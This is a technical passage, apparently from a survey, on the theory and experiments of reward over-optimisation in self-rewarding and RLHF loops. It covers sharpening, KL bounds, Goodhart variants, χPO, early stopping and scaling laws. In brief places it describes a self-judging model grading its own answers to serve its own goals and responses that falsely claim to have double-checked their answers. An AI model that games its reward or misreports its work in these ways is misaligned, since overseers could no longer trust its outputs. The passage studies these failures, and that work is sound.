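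The margin γ is the smallest gap in log-probability between the most likely response and the second most likely, across all prompts and rounds. The paper argues that exact ties are negligible, but near-ties still weaken the bound, and two responses that differ only by a comma may be nearly tied. The result also assumes realisability, which means that Π contains the exact optimum of each round. This is demanding for a language model, because raising the probabilities of whole responses to a power differs from sharpening each next-token distribution separately. The paper also proves a version for linear softmax models, which score responses by a weighted sum of fixed features, but leaves the case of full transformers unresolved.

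The paper is inconsistent about β. Its stated objective multiplies the KL divergence by 1/β, so a larger β would loosen the penalty, but its loss and proof use β in the usual way, with an optimum proportional to π_t^(1+1/β). The theorem requires β to be at most of order 1/√n, so the proof describes a loop with almost no KL penalty. With 10,000 samples, β would be about 0.01, and a single round would raise the policy to the 101st power, making a response that started 10% more likely than another about 15,000 times more likely. Under the stated objective, the exponent would be 1.01 and the policy would hardly change.

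### Confidence without correctness

These theorems define success as the model being confident in its own most likely response, whether or not that response is correct or preferred by humans. A model that replied "Yes" to every prompt with certainty would have κ = 1, the best possible value, and would fully meet this criterion. The theorem in *Why Self-Rewarding Works* gives conditions under which the policy concentrates on one response per prompt. The paper presents this result as a safeguard against collapse, but the result is itself a form of collapse if the term means concentrating on one or a few responses.

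That response may not contain the answer the model gives most often. Suppose a model answers a question correctly 90% of the time, with that 90% spread evenly over a thousand wordings, and gives one stock wrong reply 5% of the time. The wrong reply is then more than 50 times likelier than any single correct one, and sharpening moves the model towards it. Majority voting avoids this error because it counts answers regardless of wording.

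### How an anchor affects a log-probability reward

The effect of the reference model can be worked out exactly for this reward. With a moving reference, each round gives

π_(t+1) ∝ π_t exp(log π_t/β) = π_t^(1+1/β),

so after t rounds the policy is the starting model raised to the power (1+1/β)^t. When a model fed back its implicit reward, the exponent on the tilt grew by one each round. Here the exponent is multiplied each round, because a sharper policy also produces a sharper reward. A larger β slows the growth, but no finite β stops it.

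With a fixed reference, suppose the current policy is proportional to π_0^a. Its log-probability is a log π_0 plus a constant, so the next policy is π_0 exp(a log π_0/β), up to rescaling. The exponent therefore follows the rule

a ← 1 + a/β, starting from a = 1.

When β > 1, the exponent settles at β/(β−1). At β = 1 it grows by one each round, and below 1 it grows exponentially. A fixed reference stops the implicit-reward loop after one round at any β, but it bounds the exponent in this loop only when β > 1.

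The table also includes the reward that Huang and colleagues use, which stays fixed at the starting model's log-probability.

| Reward | Reference | Exponent after rounds 1 to 4, β = 2 | Exponent after rounds 1 to 3, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model's log-probability | Fixed | 1.5, 1.5, 1.5, 1.5 | 11, 11, 11 |
| Starting model's log-probability | Moving | 1.5, 2, 2.5, 3 | 11, 21, 31 |
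| Latest policy's log-probability | Fixed | 1.5, 1.75, 1.88, 1.94 | 11, 111, 1,111 |
| Latest policy's log-probability | Moving | 1.5, 2.25, 3.38, 5.06 | 11, 121, 1,331 |

At β = 0.1, keeping the reference fixed makes little difference if the reward updates. Keeping the reward fixed makes much more.

The three-response example from the previous section shows what the exponents mean. A, B and C start with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and their gold rewards are 0, 1 and 0.2, so the most probable response is also the worst. With a fixed reference and β = 2, the policy settles at 0.66, 0.24 and 0.11, and the expected gold reward falls from 0.34 to 0.26. At β = 0.1, A has 99.6% of the probability after one round under either reference. Unlike in the previous example, there is no early improvement. If A had been the best response, the same shift in probabilities would have improved the model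 very quickly.

The threshold is lower for confidence rewards that average the log-probability over tokens. If every response has H tokens, the rule becomes a ← 1 + a/(βH), and the threshold falls to β = 1/H. For 200-token responses the threshold is 0.005, so at β = 0.1 with a fixed reference, the exponent settles at about 1.05. Averaging can therefore turn a diverging loop into one that barely moves, with the same β and reference. When lengths vary, the policy is no longer a simple power of the starting model, and this calculation is only a guide.

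### Selecting responses and retraining on them

A loop can also drift without preference pairs or any explicit reward in the training objective. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues, 2024) studies a loop in which a model generates K responses, a user picks one, and the next model trains only on the picks. The motivating example is the image generator Midjourney, which offers four images per prompt. The user picks each response with probability proportional to exp(r), where r is the response's reward. This is the Bradley–Terry model extended from two options to K.

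The loop provably converges to the starting model restricted to its highest-reward responses. Responses that tie for the highest reward keep their original relative probabilities, so the model retains variety only among them. When K is very large, one round multiplies each probability by exp(r) and rescales, so t rounds match a single round of RLHF with β = 1/t. This is the same as the moving-reference result, but reached by ordinary fine-tuning. One round can multiply a response's probability by at most K, so a small K limits how much the model changes per round.

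Ferbach and colleagues write about human preferences, but their proof requires only that r stays fixed. If the model selects among its own outputs using a frozen judge, the loop maximises the judge's reward in the same way, including any errors in that reward. If the model selects by its current log-probability, r changes every round and the theorem no longer applies. In that case, when K is very large, each round squares the policy, which is the moving-reference loop above at β = 1.

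#### Mixing in original data

Now suppose that each new model trains on a mixture, with a share α of data from the original distribution and the rest from the latest selected responses. Ferbach and colleagues show that if α is greater than (K−1)/K, the policy stays within

KL(π_t‖π_ref) ≤ −log(1 − (K−1)(1−α)/α)

in every round. With two options and 75% original data, the limit is 0.41 nats. With four options, the theorem requires more than 75% original data, and at 80% the limit is 1.39 nats. They also prove that the average of exp(r) stays above its starting value, so the anchor does not cancel the whole effect of selection.

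This result limits the drift but does not show that the loop converges. Zhao, Fu and Pham (2025), in *Convergence and Stability Analysis of Self-Consuming Generative Models with Heterogeneous Human Curation*, prove that it does, under the same condition on α and with users whose tastes vary. The distance to a unique limit shrinks by a factor of at least 1/(K(1−α)) each round. They do not settle whether the loop converges for smaller α when K is finite. With an unlimited number of options, they show that any positive α is enough if the starting model gives some probability to the highest-reward responses and rewards are bounded.

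Zhao and colleagues also show that the limit is unstable without original data. A tiny change in the reward can change which response ranks first, and the loop then converges to a different response. This matters for self-labelling because a model's scores for its best few responses may differ by less than the error in those scores. With enough original data, a small change in the reward has only a small effect on the policy.

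For any K and any way of selecting responses, mixing also keeps each response's probability at or above a fraction α of its original value, so no response the starting model could produce ever falls to zero probability. With the log-probability reward, a KL penalty guarantees no such minimum when β is 1 or less.

The floor protects variety, but it does not guarantee quality. Take the earlier version of the three-response example, where the model's reward ranks C first and the tilts for A, B and C are 1, 1.5 and 2. With very large K, the formula from Zhao and colleagues gives these limits:

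| Share of original data | A | B | C | Gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% (no self-training) | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.34 |
| 50% | 0.38 | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.37 |
| 10% | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.79 | 0.27 |
| 0% | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.20 |

If half of the training data is original, the model ends up better than it started. With a tenth, none of the three responses disappears, but the model ends up worse than it started. If the model selects by its current log-probability instead, making half of the data original stops A at 71% rather than 100%, but the gold reward still falls to 0.20. DICE uses a related form of mixing, adding pairs from its original preference data to later rounds.

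Ferbach and colleagues tested the loop with an image generator trained on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small images split equally among ten classes. They rewarded each image by a separate classifier's confidence about its class, whichever class that was. Over ten rounds the average reward rose, but some classes became much more common than others. When two-thirds of the data in each round was real, the classes stayed roughly balanced and the reward still rose before levelling off.

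Real data helps less when an attacker manipulates the selection. In CIFAR-10 experiments from *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025), an attacker chose some of the training images to push the model away from users' preferences. Adding real data moved the outputs closer to the real distribution, but a limited amount did not undo the attack. A self-judging model with a consistent bias might pose a similar problem, though it would not deliberately choose the most damaging examples.

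#### Two models that train on each other's outputs

All of these results concern one model in isolation. Zhang, Wei and Zhang (2026), in *When and How Human Curation Backfires*, study two models that each train on real data, their own outputs and the other's outputs. They prove that the pair converges if both use enough real data. But adding more selected data for one model can lower that model's own reward, because the change also affects the other model, whose outputs the first then trains on.

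Their worked example does not fully support this. The formula gives a negative effect at the stable point, but each pass through the two models multiplies one component of any error by about −1.6, so training would move away from that point. Their CIFAR-10 experiment is better evidence. One model's users preferred warm colours and the other's preferred cool ones. Raising the share of selected data for the warm model from 50% to 60% increased its reward when it took 30% or less of its synthetic data from the other model, but reduced its reward when it took more, even though training had settled.

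Zhang and colleagues also prove that, above the required level of real data, each model's final reward differs from what real data alone would give by at most an amount proportional to its share of synthetic data. The bound applies to gains as well as losses, so real data limits both the harm from a bad selector and the benefit from a good one. The proof assumes that the loss is strongly convex (bowl-shaped, with a single minimum), which is not true of neural networks.

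## What a KL limit guarantees when the reward is wrong

In the three-response example, the gold reward peaked at 0.33 nats from the starting model and was below its initial value at 1.12 nats. This suggests keeping the KL divergence from the starting model below some limit K as a safeguard. How much protection the limit gives depends on the kind of error in the reward.

### Four ways for a proxy to fail

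*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes four forms of the law, each of which could occur when a model labels its own responses.

The regressional form of Goodhart's law occurs because selecting for a high score also selects for error in the score. If a judge gives the same answer 3.7 on one reading and 4.3 on another, some answers will rank highest because of a lucky grade. The winners are still better than average, but by less than their scores suggest. Manheim and Garrabrant regard this as unavoidable with any inexact measure. *Embedded Agency* (2019) treats it as the easiest form to beat, because we can use Bayes' rule to work out how far to discount a high score.

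In the extremal form, selection pushes responses into a region where the usual relationship between score and quality no longer holds. The proxy may be a simplification that fits only ordinary cases. For example, a judge may learn that examples help from answers that contain one or two, then still give extra marks for a twentieth. Or the relationship itself may change, for instance if the judge can't follow arguments beyond a certain length and starts grading their tone.

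The causal form occurs when training changes a feature that correlates with quality but does not cause it. Gao and colleagues give the example of answer length. Informative answers tend to be longer, so a reward model may score longer answers higher, and training on that reward produces longer answers that are no more informative.

In the adversarial form of Goodhart's law, an agent with different goals exploits the measure. In a self-labelling loop, the same network writes and grades the answers, so a model with its own goals could give high grades to answers that serve those goals. Gao and colleagues did not expect such exploitation in their 2022 experiments because the models were too weak, and they warned that their scaling laws might not hold for models capable of it.

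A KL limit mainly addresses the extremal form, by keeping the policy near the kind of responses for which the proxy worked. It does not correct a judge's mistakes about ordinary responses.

### The most that K nats can change

Suppose the gold rewards of the starting model's responses follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. Aouad and colleagues prove that no policy within K nats of the starting model can then have an average gold reward more than σ√(2K) above μ.

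For any score f, the policy's average of f is at most

K + log E₀[e^f],

where E₀ is an average over the starting model's responses. This follows from the exact solution of the KL-penalised objective given earlier. With f as the reward and β = 1, the highest possible value of E[f] − KL is log Z, and Z is E₀[e^f].

Now let f = t(R − μ), where R is the gold reward and t is any positive number. For a normal distribution, E₀[e^f] is e^(t²σ²/2). If Δ is the policy's gain in average gold reward, the inequality becomes

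tΔ ≤ K + t²σ²/2.

Dividing by t gives Δ ≤ K/t + tσ²/2. The right-hand side is smallest at t = √(2K)/σ, where it equals σ√(2K).

The upper bound on the gain therefore doubles each time the KL quadruples, from one standard deviation at 0.5 nats to two at 2 nats and four at 8 nats.

The same argument with −R in place of R shows that the gold reward cannot fall by more than σ√(2K) either. This bound is the protection a KL limit gives against a bad reward, and it holds for any proxy because the proof doesn't depend on the proxy. It is not very strong, since a KL of half a nat allows the gold reward to fall by a full standard deviation.

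Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, derive the exact gain in whatever reward the policy optimises. It is

β[KL(π\*‖π_0) + KL(π_0‖π\*)].

Averaging log(π\*/π_0) = r/β − log Z under each of the two policies and subtracting shows that the gain in mean reward is β times the sum of the two KL divergences between them. For normally distributed rewards, both divergences equal σ²/(2β²), so the gain is σ²/β, which equals σ√(2K). A policy that optimised the gold reward itself would therefore reach the bound.

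In practice, training can increase KL without achieving the reward gain that KL allows. Monteiro Paes and colleagues tested DPO and two reinforcement-learning algorithms, PPO and GRPO, on summarisation and safety tasks. All three fell well short of the best possible reward at every KL tested. Drawing many responses and keeping the highest-scoring one came close to the best possible reward, but required almost 10,000 responses per prompt at the high end of the KL range.

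#### An imperfect proxy with normal errors

If the proxy and gold rewards are jointly normal with correlation ρ, the same algebra gives a gold gain of ρσ√(2K). At ρ = 0.7, a KL divergence of 2 nats raises the gold reward by 1.4 standard deviations instead of 2. Regressional error thus removes the same fraction of the gain at every distance, and a tighter KL limit only reduces the gain further. If ρ is negative, the gold reward falls from the first step. The gold reward doesn't rise and then fall in either case, so there is no intermediate distance at which it is best to stop.

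Monteiro Paes and colleagues describe the harm from a wrong proxy as growing exponentially with the error and with 1/β. The exponential comes from the tilt, exp(r/β), and is a worst case. If the rewards are jointly normal, the gap in expected gold reward between the policy tilted towards the gold reward and the one tilted towards the proxy is −Cov(gold reward, error)/β. This gap grows only linearly in 1/β and is zero when the error is independent of the gold reward.

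They also show that averaging n independent reward models shrinks the harm in proportion to 1/√n if the models have no shared bias. Adding more models does not remove a shared bias. Similarly, if one judge grades each answer many times, averaging the grades should reduce the variation between readings but leave the judge's consistent mistakes.

#### Limits on each round

As the three-response example showed, small steps can add up to a large move. With a moving reference and a normally distributed reward, the total KL after t rounds is t² times the first round's, because the tilt is t times as large. If every round moves the policy 0.125 nats from its predecessor, the policy is 8 nats from the starting model after eight rounds. The largest possible gain or loss rises from half a standard deviation after the first round to four after the eighth.

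### A ceiling set by the number of comparisons

The √(2K) bound allows larger gains as the policy moves further from the reference policy. Aouad and colleagues prove that having a limited number of preference comparisons also caps the gain, and that allowing more KL divergence does not raise this cap.

Their model has a large universe of responses, each with a gold reward drawn independently from the same normal distribution. Each response is relevant to a given prompt with probability p. The data consist of M comparisons, and whoever chose the pairs knew neither the rewards nor the prompt. The starting policy is reward-blind, which means that its choices do not depend on the gold rewards, so it earns μ on average. Any policy that learns from the comparisons and stays within K nats then satisfies

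Δ ≤ σ√(2 min{K, log(1+2pM)}).

The K term is the bound already proved. The other term comes from counting the responses that were compared. M comparisons include at most 2M responses and give no information about the rest, whose expected reward is still μ. The policy can therefore do no better than pick the best relevant response among those compared, and on average at most 2pM of them are relevant. Applying the calculation with e^f to the maximum of that many normal draws gives σ√(2 log(1+2pM)). The result holds for noisy labels and for any method of fitting a proxy.

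With 10,000 comparisons and p = 1%, log(1+2pM) is 5.3 nats and the ceiling is 3.3 standard deviations. A hundred times as much data raises the ceiling only to 4.5. Aouad and colleagues recommend increasing the KL budget in step with log(pM). Their experiments, covered in the next section, closely fit the predicted dependence on M.

Quality need not fall once K passes the ceiling. To show that the bound is nearly tight, Aouad and colleagues construct a proxy that scores each response by its expected gold reward given the comparisons. The average proxy and gold rewards are then equal for any policy learned from the comparisons, so raising K further leads to a plateau rather than a decline. Scoring responses this way is the Bayesian discount that *Embedded Agency* recommends. Quality falls only if the proxy is overconfident about responses on which the comparisons provide little information.

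#### What the ceiling implies for self-labelling

The theorem by Aouad and colleagues has a direct consequence for self-labelling, though they do not discuss it. Suppose people label M comparisons, the developer fits a reward to them, and that reward labels all the pairs in later rounds. Even after many rounds and millions of new pairs, the final policy has learned from only M human-labelled comparisons, so K can grow while the ceiling stays the same.

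If the policy's KL divergence from the starting model is 0.125 nats after the first round and grows as the square of the number of rounds, it passes 5.3 nats in the seventh round. Further rounds move the policy farther from the starting model without raising its maximum possible gain.

One objection is that a pretrained model is not reward-blind. A model trained on chemistry textbooks may give a balanced equation a higher probability than an unbalanced one, and it may detect mistakes that no comparison covered. In the sharpening experiments described earlier, correct responses tended to have higher log-probabilities. If the starting model contains information about quality, the log(1+2pM) term no longer applies, and self-labelled rounds could raise quality past it by using that information. The K term still applies as long as σ describes the gold rewards of the starting model's responses.

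This reply is convincing, but it only raises the ceiling, because a loop without outside labels still adds no new information about quality. Gains can continue for a while, since it may take several rounds to bring out the information already in the model. We can't use the theorem to calculate the new ceiling, because nobody knows how many comparisons pretraining is equivalent to.

### When a few responses have enormous scores

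A policy can have a low KL divergence and a high proxy reward with no improvement in the gold reward. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows this for a proxy equal to the gold reward plus a heavy-tailed error, meaning that the probability of the error exceeding x falls more slowly than any exponential.

A policy can produce the very rare responses whose reward errors exceed some large t with probability c/t, where c is a constant. These responses score at least t, so they raise the average proxy score by about c or more. The KL divergence is about (c/t) times the logarithm of the factor by which their probability increases. If the errors have a heavy tail, that logarithm grows more slowly than t, so the KL divergence approaches zero as t rises.

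For example, suppose the error exceeds x with probability x⁻³ for x above 1, so it exceeds 1,000 one time in a billion. A policy that raises that probability to 1% adds about 15 to the average proxy score with a KL divergence of 0.15 nats. Producing errors above a million once in 100,000 responses also adds about 15, with a KL divergence of only 0.0003 nats. If the error were normal with the same standard deviation, a KL divergence of 0.15 nats would add less than half a point.

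If the error is independent of the gold reward, the extra responses are no better than average, and the gold reward does not change. The KL limit has still prevented a large fall in quality, but the large rise in proxy reward at low KL does not show whether quality has improved. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) finds that more selection can also do harm. If the error follows a power law with a thicker tail than the gold reward, the proxy and gold rewards can be negatively correlated among the top-scoring responses.

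The exact solution used in the earlier sections also fails when the reward is heavy-tailed. Its normalising constant Z, the average of exp(r/β), is then infinite for every β, so the KL-penalised objective has no optimum.

Reward models so far do not seem to behave like this. Kwa and colleagues had the Starling 7B reward model score 16,000 texts from Llama 7B-chat, and the scores looked roughly normal. They also searched for strings with unusually high scores. A policy that produced the highest-scoring string 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of about 13 nats from the starting model and gain about 0.02 in reward. The starting model would almost never write such a string, so the KL penalty is very effective against it.

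Most self-assigned rewards cannot have a heavy upper tail. A rubric score has a maximum of five, a majority-vote reward is 0 or 1, and a log-probability is never above zero. The implicit reward, β log(π_1/π_0), has no maximum, but its upper tail is light under the starting model. The average of π_1/π_0 over the starting model's responses is exactly 1, so the probability of a response with an implicit reward above s is at most e^(−s/β). If the reference is updated each round, this bound can fail in the second round, because the relevant average is then over π_1's responses and can be very large.

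When a model judges its own responses, exploits that require only a small KL divergence from the starting model are probably a greater danger than extreme ones. Suppose 5% of the starting model's responses claim to have double-checked the answer, and the judge scores responses higher for making that claim. Every response can be made to include it with a KL divergence of only log 20, or about 3 nats.

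#### Light tails are not enough

Kwa and colleagues also prove that if the gold reward is unbounded, and the error is light-tailed and independent of it, then the gold reward grows without limit as β approaches zero. They doubt that independence holds in practice, and give an example of what can go wrong without it.

In the example, the gold reward is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The judge makes no error on responses with gold rewards below −1 or above 1. Between those values its errors average zero but have a standard deviation of 2. It is therefore right on average at every level of quality, and only erratic about middling responses. Now keep only the responses whose proxy score exceeds a threshold:

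| Proxy threshold | KL from start (nats) | Average gold reward |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1.0 | 0.74 |
| 2 | 2.0 | 0.57 |
| 3 | 3.0 | 0.34 |
| 4 | 4.0 | 0.32 |

The gold reward falls because the highest scores increasingly come from middling responses with large errors. Kwa and colleagues state that the gold reward returns to zero for extreme thresholds. Working through the example shows that it instead recovers slowly towards 1, whereas with independent errors it could grow without limit. So over-optimisation can occur within a few nats, even with light tails and a judge that has no overall bias.

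### Penalising the ratio instead of its logarithm

KL divergence is a poor measure of how far a policy has moved beyond the data used to learn its reward. Suppose a policy gives 10% of its probability to a response that the starting model produces one time in a billion. The KL divergence is only about 1.7 nats, but 100,000 pairs sampled from the starting model would almost certainly not include the response, so its reward would be extrapolated from other responses.

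Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, propose penalising the probability ratio itself. They measure coverage by

C^π = E_π[π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)],

which equals 1 when the policy matches the reference and about 10 million in the example above. For a policy that always gives the same response, it reduces to the coverage coefficient in the sharpening theorems. The χ² divergence is (C^π − 1)/2, so penalising one penalises the other.

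The ratio matters because it controls how errors in the reward carry over from one policy to another. The policy's average error is the reference's average of the error multiplied by π/π_ref. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, its size is at most

√C^π × (root-mean-square error on the reference's responses).

If C^π is 4, the policy's average error is at most twice the error on the reference's responses. If C^π is 10 million, it can be up to about 3,000 times as large. A small KL divergence does not give a comparable guarantee.

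The resulting method, χPO, changes one line of DPO. It replaces log(π/π_ref) with π/π_ref + log(π/π_ref), and clips very large values. When rewards lie between 0 and R, the optimal policy can multiply a response's probability by at most about 1 + R/β, compared with exp(R/β) under a KL penalty alone. For R = 1 and β = 0.1, the limits are about 11 and 22,000. Under χPO, the one-in-a-billion response could rise only to about one in 90 million.

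Huang and colleagues prove that, with n labelled pairs, χPO's gold reward falls short of that of any other policy π\* by at most order √(C^π\*/n). The data therefore need to cover only a good policy, whereas the guarantees for DPO require them to cover every policy training might choose. The bound also contains a factor that grows exponentially with R, and the best β depends on quantities the developer does not know. χPO is designed to be slow to favour rare responses, including good ones. Huang and colleagues also show that no method can offer such a guarantee if the preferences do not come from a single underlying reward.

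The theorem assumes that labels follow the gold reward. If the model labels its own pairs, more pairs bring the policy closer to the best one by the model's own standard, which may be wrong. But the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality holds wherever the proxy came from. A developer could estimate the judge's root-mean-square error by having people check it on a sample of the starting model's responses, then multiply by √C^π to bound the error after training.

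### Stopping early

A developer who trusts neither penalty could try to stop training before quality falls. Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, derive a stopping rule from the geometry of the problem. They study environments with finitely many states and actions and represent each policy as a vector of how often it takes each action in each state. For a model answering one prompt, the vector is the list of its response probabilities. The average reward is a linear function of the vector, so each reward corresponds to a direction.

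Training moves the policy in the proxy's direction until it reaches the edge of the set of possible policies, where some probability reaches zero. The policy then moves along the edge. If the angle between the proxy and gold directions is less than 90°, moving towards the edge raises the gold reward, but moving along it may lower the gold reward. In the three-response example, the gold reward falls when A has little probability left.

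Suppose the angle between the proxy and gold directions is at most θ. If the policy moves at an angle φ to the proxy direction, the gold reward can fall only if φ + θ exceeds 90°. The cosine of φ is the gain in proxy reward per unit of distance, as a share of the largest gain possible. The rule is to stop training when this share drops below sin θ, which is one half for θ = 30°.

In the three-response example, the true angle is 73.5°, so the threshold is 0.96. The shares for the first four rounds of moving-reference training are 0.99, 1.00, 0.97 and 0.90. The rule therefore stops training after round 3, where the gold reward peaks at 0.43. A developer who wrongly believed that the angle was 60° would stop one round late, with a gold reward of 0.41, and one who believed it was 80° would stop one round early, with a gold reward of 0.42.

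Karwowski and colleagues tested the rule on small artificial environments such as grid worlds. Without it, the gold reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of their experiments. The rule prevented every such fall, but it lost 10% to 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment. This happens because the rule stops training as soon as any reward within θ of the proxy might fall, even if most would still rise.

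The rule also needs a value for θ, which a self-labelling loop cannot supply. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating it from a limited number of expert judgements. For a language model, the vector has an entry for every possible response, so a developer would also have to estimate distances from samples.

### When the proxy changes along with the policy

The results on heavy tails, χPO and early stopping all assume a fixed proxy reward throughout training. When a model judges its own answers, the proxy changes every round, so the guarantees need checking again.

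The σ√(2K) bound still holds, because it involves only the final policy, the starting model and the gold reward. The ceiling from M comparisons also holds under its own assumptions, however far the policy moves, since each new judge is still trained on the same human comparisons. The σ√(2K) bound gives useful protection only if something limits the total KL from the starting model, and a moving reference does not limit that total.

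Even with a fixed reference, a constant β does not cap the KL divergence when the judge changes. β sets the penalty per nat, but the optimal policy's divergence also depends on the spread of the judge's scores. For normally distributed scores with standard deviation s, that divergence is s²/(2β²) nats. If a round of training doubles the standard deviation of the judge's scores, the same β allows four times the KL. A developer who wants the protection of the σ√(2K) bound has to measure the divergence and cap it directly.

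The coverage inequality applies to whichever judge is current, but the judge's error on the starting model's responses may have changed, so people would have to measure that error again each round. Moving the reference each round weakens χPO much as it weakens a KL penalty. For example, if each round can multiply a response's probability by 11, four rounds can multiply it by nearly 15,000.

The geometric test compares two policies under one proxy, so a developer could apply it to each round separately with a new estimate of θ. The test would then no longer identify the best overall stopping point, because a later judge might be more accurate. If the judge drifts until its angle to the gold reward exceeds 90°, the next round can lower quality from its first step.

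Kwa and colleagues' positive result is the hardest to apply to a model trained on its own preferences. It requires the judge's errors to be independent of response quality, but a judge trained on its own labels has learned from responses that earlier rounds selected partly because it misjudged them.

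## Experiments with a known true reward

To test the bounds in the previous section, researchers need a gold reward they can measure at every stage of training. Human judgements are the natural choice, but a single curve would take thousands of them, so Gao and colleagues used the scores of a large reward model as the gold reward instead.

In their design, the large model, known as the gold model, labels pairs of responses, and a smaller proxy model learns from those labels. The researchers then optimise a policy against the proxy alone and use the gold model to score the responses the policy produced during optimisation. Because the gold model influences the policy only through the original labels, the proxy and gold scores can differ, and the researchers can plot both against the KL divergence from the starting model.

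The gold model had 6 billion parameters and the proxies had between 3 million and 3 billion. Most policies had 1.2 billion, and all the models came from the GPT-3 family. The gold model compared 100,000 pairs of responses and always marked the one with the higher gold score as the winner. Gao and colleagues set the starting model's average score to zero under every reward model and scaled the gold scores to a standard deviation of 1.

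One of their prompts was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" They sampled many responses and kept the one that a 12-million-parameter proxy scored highest. The best of 10 was "A sponge", with a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. The best of 100 described a tornado, with a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. The best of 30,000 explained that a pothole lets water into a road, with a proxy score of 0.95 and a gold score of 0.55.

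The gold model gave the pothole a higher score than the sponge. Its scores count as the true reward only because the experiment defines them that way. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that the gap between labels and what people want is another source of over-optimisation, which their design leaves out.

### Formulas for the rise and fall

Averaged over many prompts, the gold scores follow a much smoother path than they do for one riddle. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model. For best-of-n, the method used on the riddle, the gain in average gold reward is close to

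R = d(a − b d).

For reinforcement learning with PPO, it is close to

R = d(a − b log d).

The coefficients a and b differ by method and proxy. In both formulas, a sets how steeply the gold reward climbs and b sets how soon it starts to fall. With b = 0, the first formula reduces to the jointly normal case from the previous section, where the gain was ρσ√(2K) and never fell. Gao and colleagues think b mostly reflects the extremal form of Goodhart's law, because the policy's responses move away from those the proxy was trained on.

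They chose the best-of-n formula after seeing data up to n = 1,000 (about 6 nats), and it correctly predicted results up to n = 60,000 (about 10 nats). The reinforcement-learning formula can't be right very near the start, where it implies an infinite slope. The alternatives they tried either extrapolated worse or needed an extra parameter.

To show how the formulas behave, this example uses made-up coefficients of a = 0.8 and b = 0.2 for best-of-n, and a = 0.3 and b = 0.1 for reinforcement learning.

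| KL from start (nats) | n that gives this KL | Gold gain, best-of-n | Gold gain, reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.64 | 4 | 0.51 | 0.26 |
| 4.0 | 147 | 0.80 | 0.46 |
| 5.9 | 1,000 | 0.76 | 0.51 |
| 10 | 60,000 | 0.53 | 0.58 |
| 55 | out of reach | – | 0.74 |
| 403 | out of reach | – | 0 |

The gain from best-of-n peaks at d = a/(2b), which is a KL of 4 nats here. By n = 60,000, it has fallen almost back to its value at n = 4. The gain from reinforcement learning peaks at d = e^(a/b − 1), which is a KL of 55 nats here, and falls to zero at about 7.4 times the peak's KL for any values of a and b.

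In the real experiments too, reinforcement learning used far more KL than best-of-n, both to improve the policy and to over-optimise it. Best-of-n searches close to the starting model, so its KL grows only with log n, whereas the KL of a policy under PPO without a penalty grew roughly with the square of the number of steps. A safe KL limit for one method is therefore a poor guide to a safe limit for another. When Gao and colleagues plotted gold score against proxy score instead of KL, the two methods looked much more alike, though reinforcement learning reached a higher peak.

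### Size and data

Larger proxies led to less over-optimisation. For reinforcement learning, the same value of the coefficient *a* fitted proxies of every size, while the coefficient *b* fell smoothly as the proxy grew. Small changes in *b* have large effects. In the made-up example, cutting *b* from 0.1 to 0.08 moves the peak from 55 to about 245 nats and raises the maximum gain from 0.74 to 1.25.

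Policy size mattered less. A 6-billion-parameter policy started with a higher gold score than the 1.2-billion-parameter one and gained less from training, but the two peaked at almost the same KL. When a model judges itself, the policy and the proxy are the same network, so enlarging one enlarges the other. The results on proxy size suggest that larger self-judging models would over-optimise later, if their judging improves with size as it did for proxies trained on gold labels.

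Training on more comparisons also helped. With fewer than about 2,000, proxies of every size did little better than chance. One pass over four times as much data improved the gold score substantially, while four passes over the same data did not change it.

### What the KL penalty changed

Gao and colleagues ran most of their reinforcement learning without a KL penalty, which penalises the policy for moving away from the starting model. In a separate set of runs, they varied the penalty's weight. Policies at the same distance from the starting model had about the same gold reward, whether the penalty was strong or absent. The penalty made the policy settle closer to the starting model, so it affected the gold reward in the same way as stopping early.

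Policies trained with a KL penalty had higher proxy scores than unpenalised policies at the same KL, but no measurable improvement in gold reward, so the penalty made the proxy more misleading. Gao and colleagues warn that these results may be sensitive to their training settings.

If the finding holds more widely, a fixed reference prevents over-optimisation only when β is large enough to stop the policy before the peak. Choosing that β requires some idea of where the peak is, and the example with b shows that a modest change in the proxy can move the peak a long way.

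PPO contains a second restraint, which discourages each update from moving far from a recent policy. Gao and colleagues report that this restraint seemed to cause less over-optimisation than an explicit penalty on distance from the starting policy, and that they did not know why. This difference does not follow from the exact algebra, but the algebra assumes that training reaches the optimum, whereas PPO takes small steps and stops well short of it.

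### DPO without a separate proxy

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, found the same rise and fall with DPO, even though a DPO policy never queries a reward model during training and so has no obvious proxy to exploit. They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on 92,000 pairs of summaries of Reddit posts. They tried seven values of β for each of three methods: DPO, IPO and SLiC, whose loss stops pushing a pair apart once the gap between winner and loser reaches a set margin.

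Quality was measured by win rate, which is how often GPT-4 preferred the model's summary to the one in the dataset on 256 held-out posts. This is a weaker standard than a gold reward model that also produced the training labels, because GPT-4 may disagree with the people who labelled the summaries. Some of the fall in win rate could reflect that disagreement rather than worse summaries. But GPT-4 took no part in training, so it is still an outside standard.

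For all three methods, the win rate rose with KL and then fell. A smaller β led to a larger KL by the end of training, as expected with a weaker penalty. With the weakest penalties, the 6.9-billion-parameter models reached their highest win rate after only a quarter of one pass through the data. Over the rest of the pass, the win rate fell while the KL kept growing.

Each model kept the same reference throughout, and none labelled any data. Over-optimisation can therefore occur within a single round of DPO on human labels, even with a fixed reference. A developer who trains for a full pass in each round may go past the peak before the second round begins.

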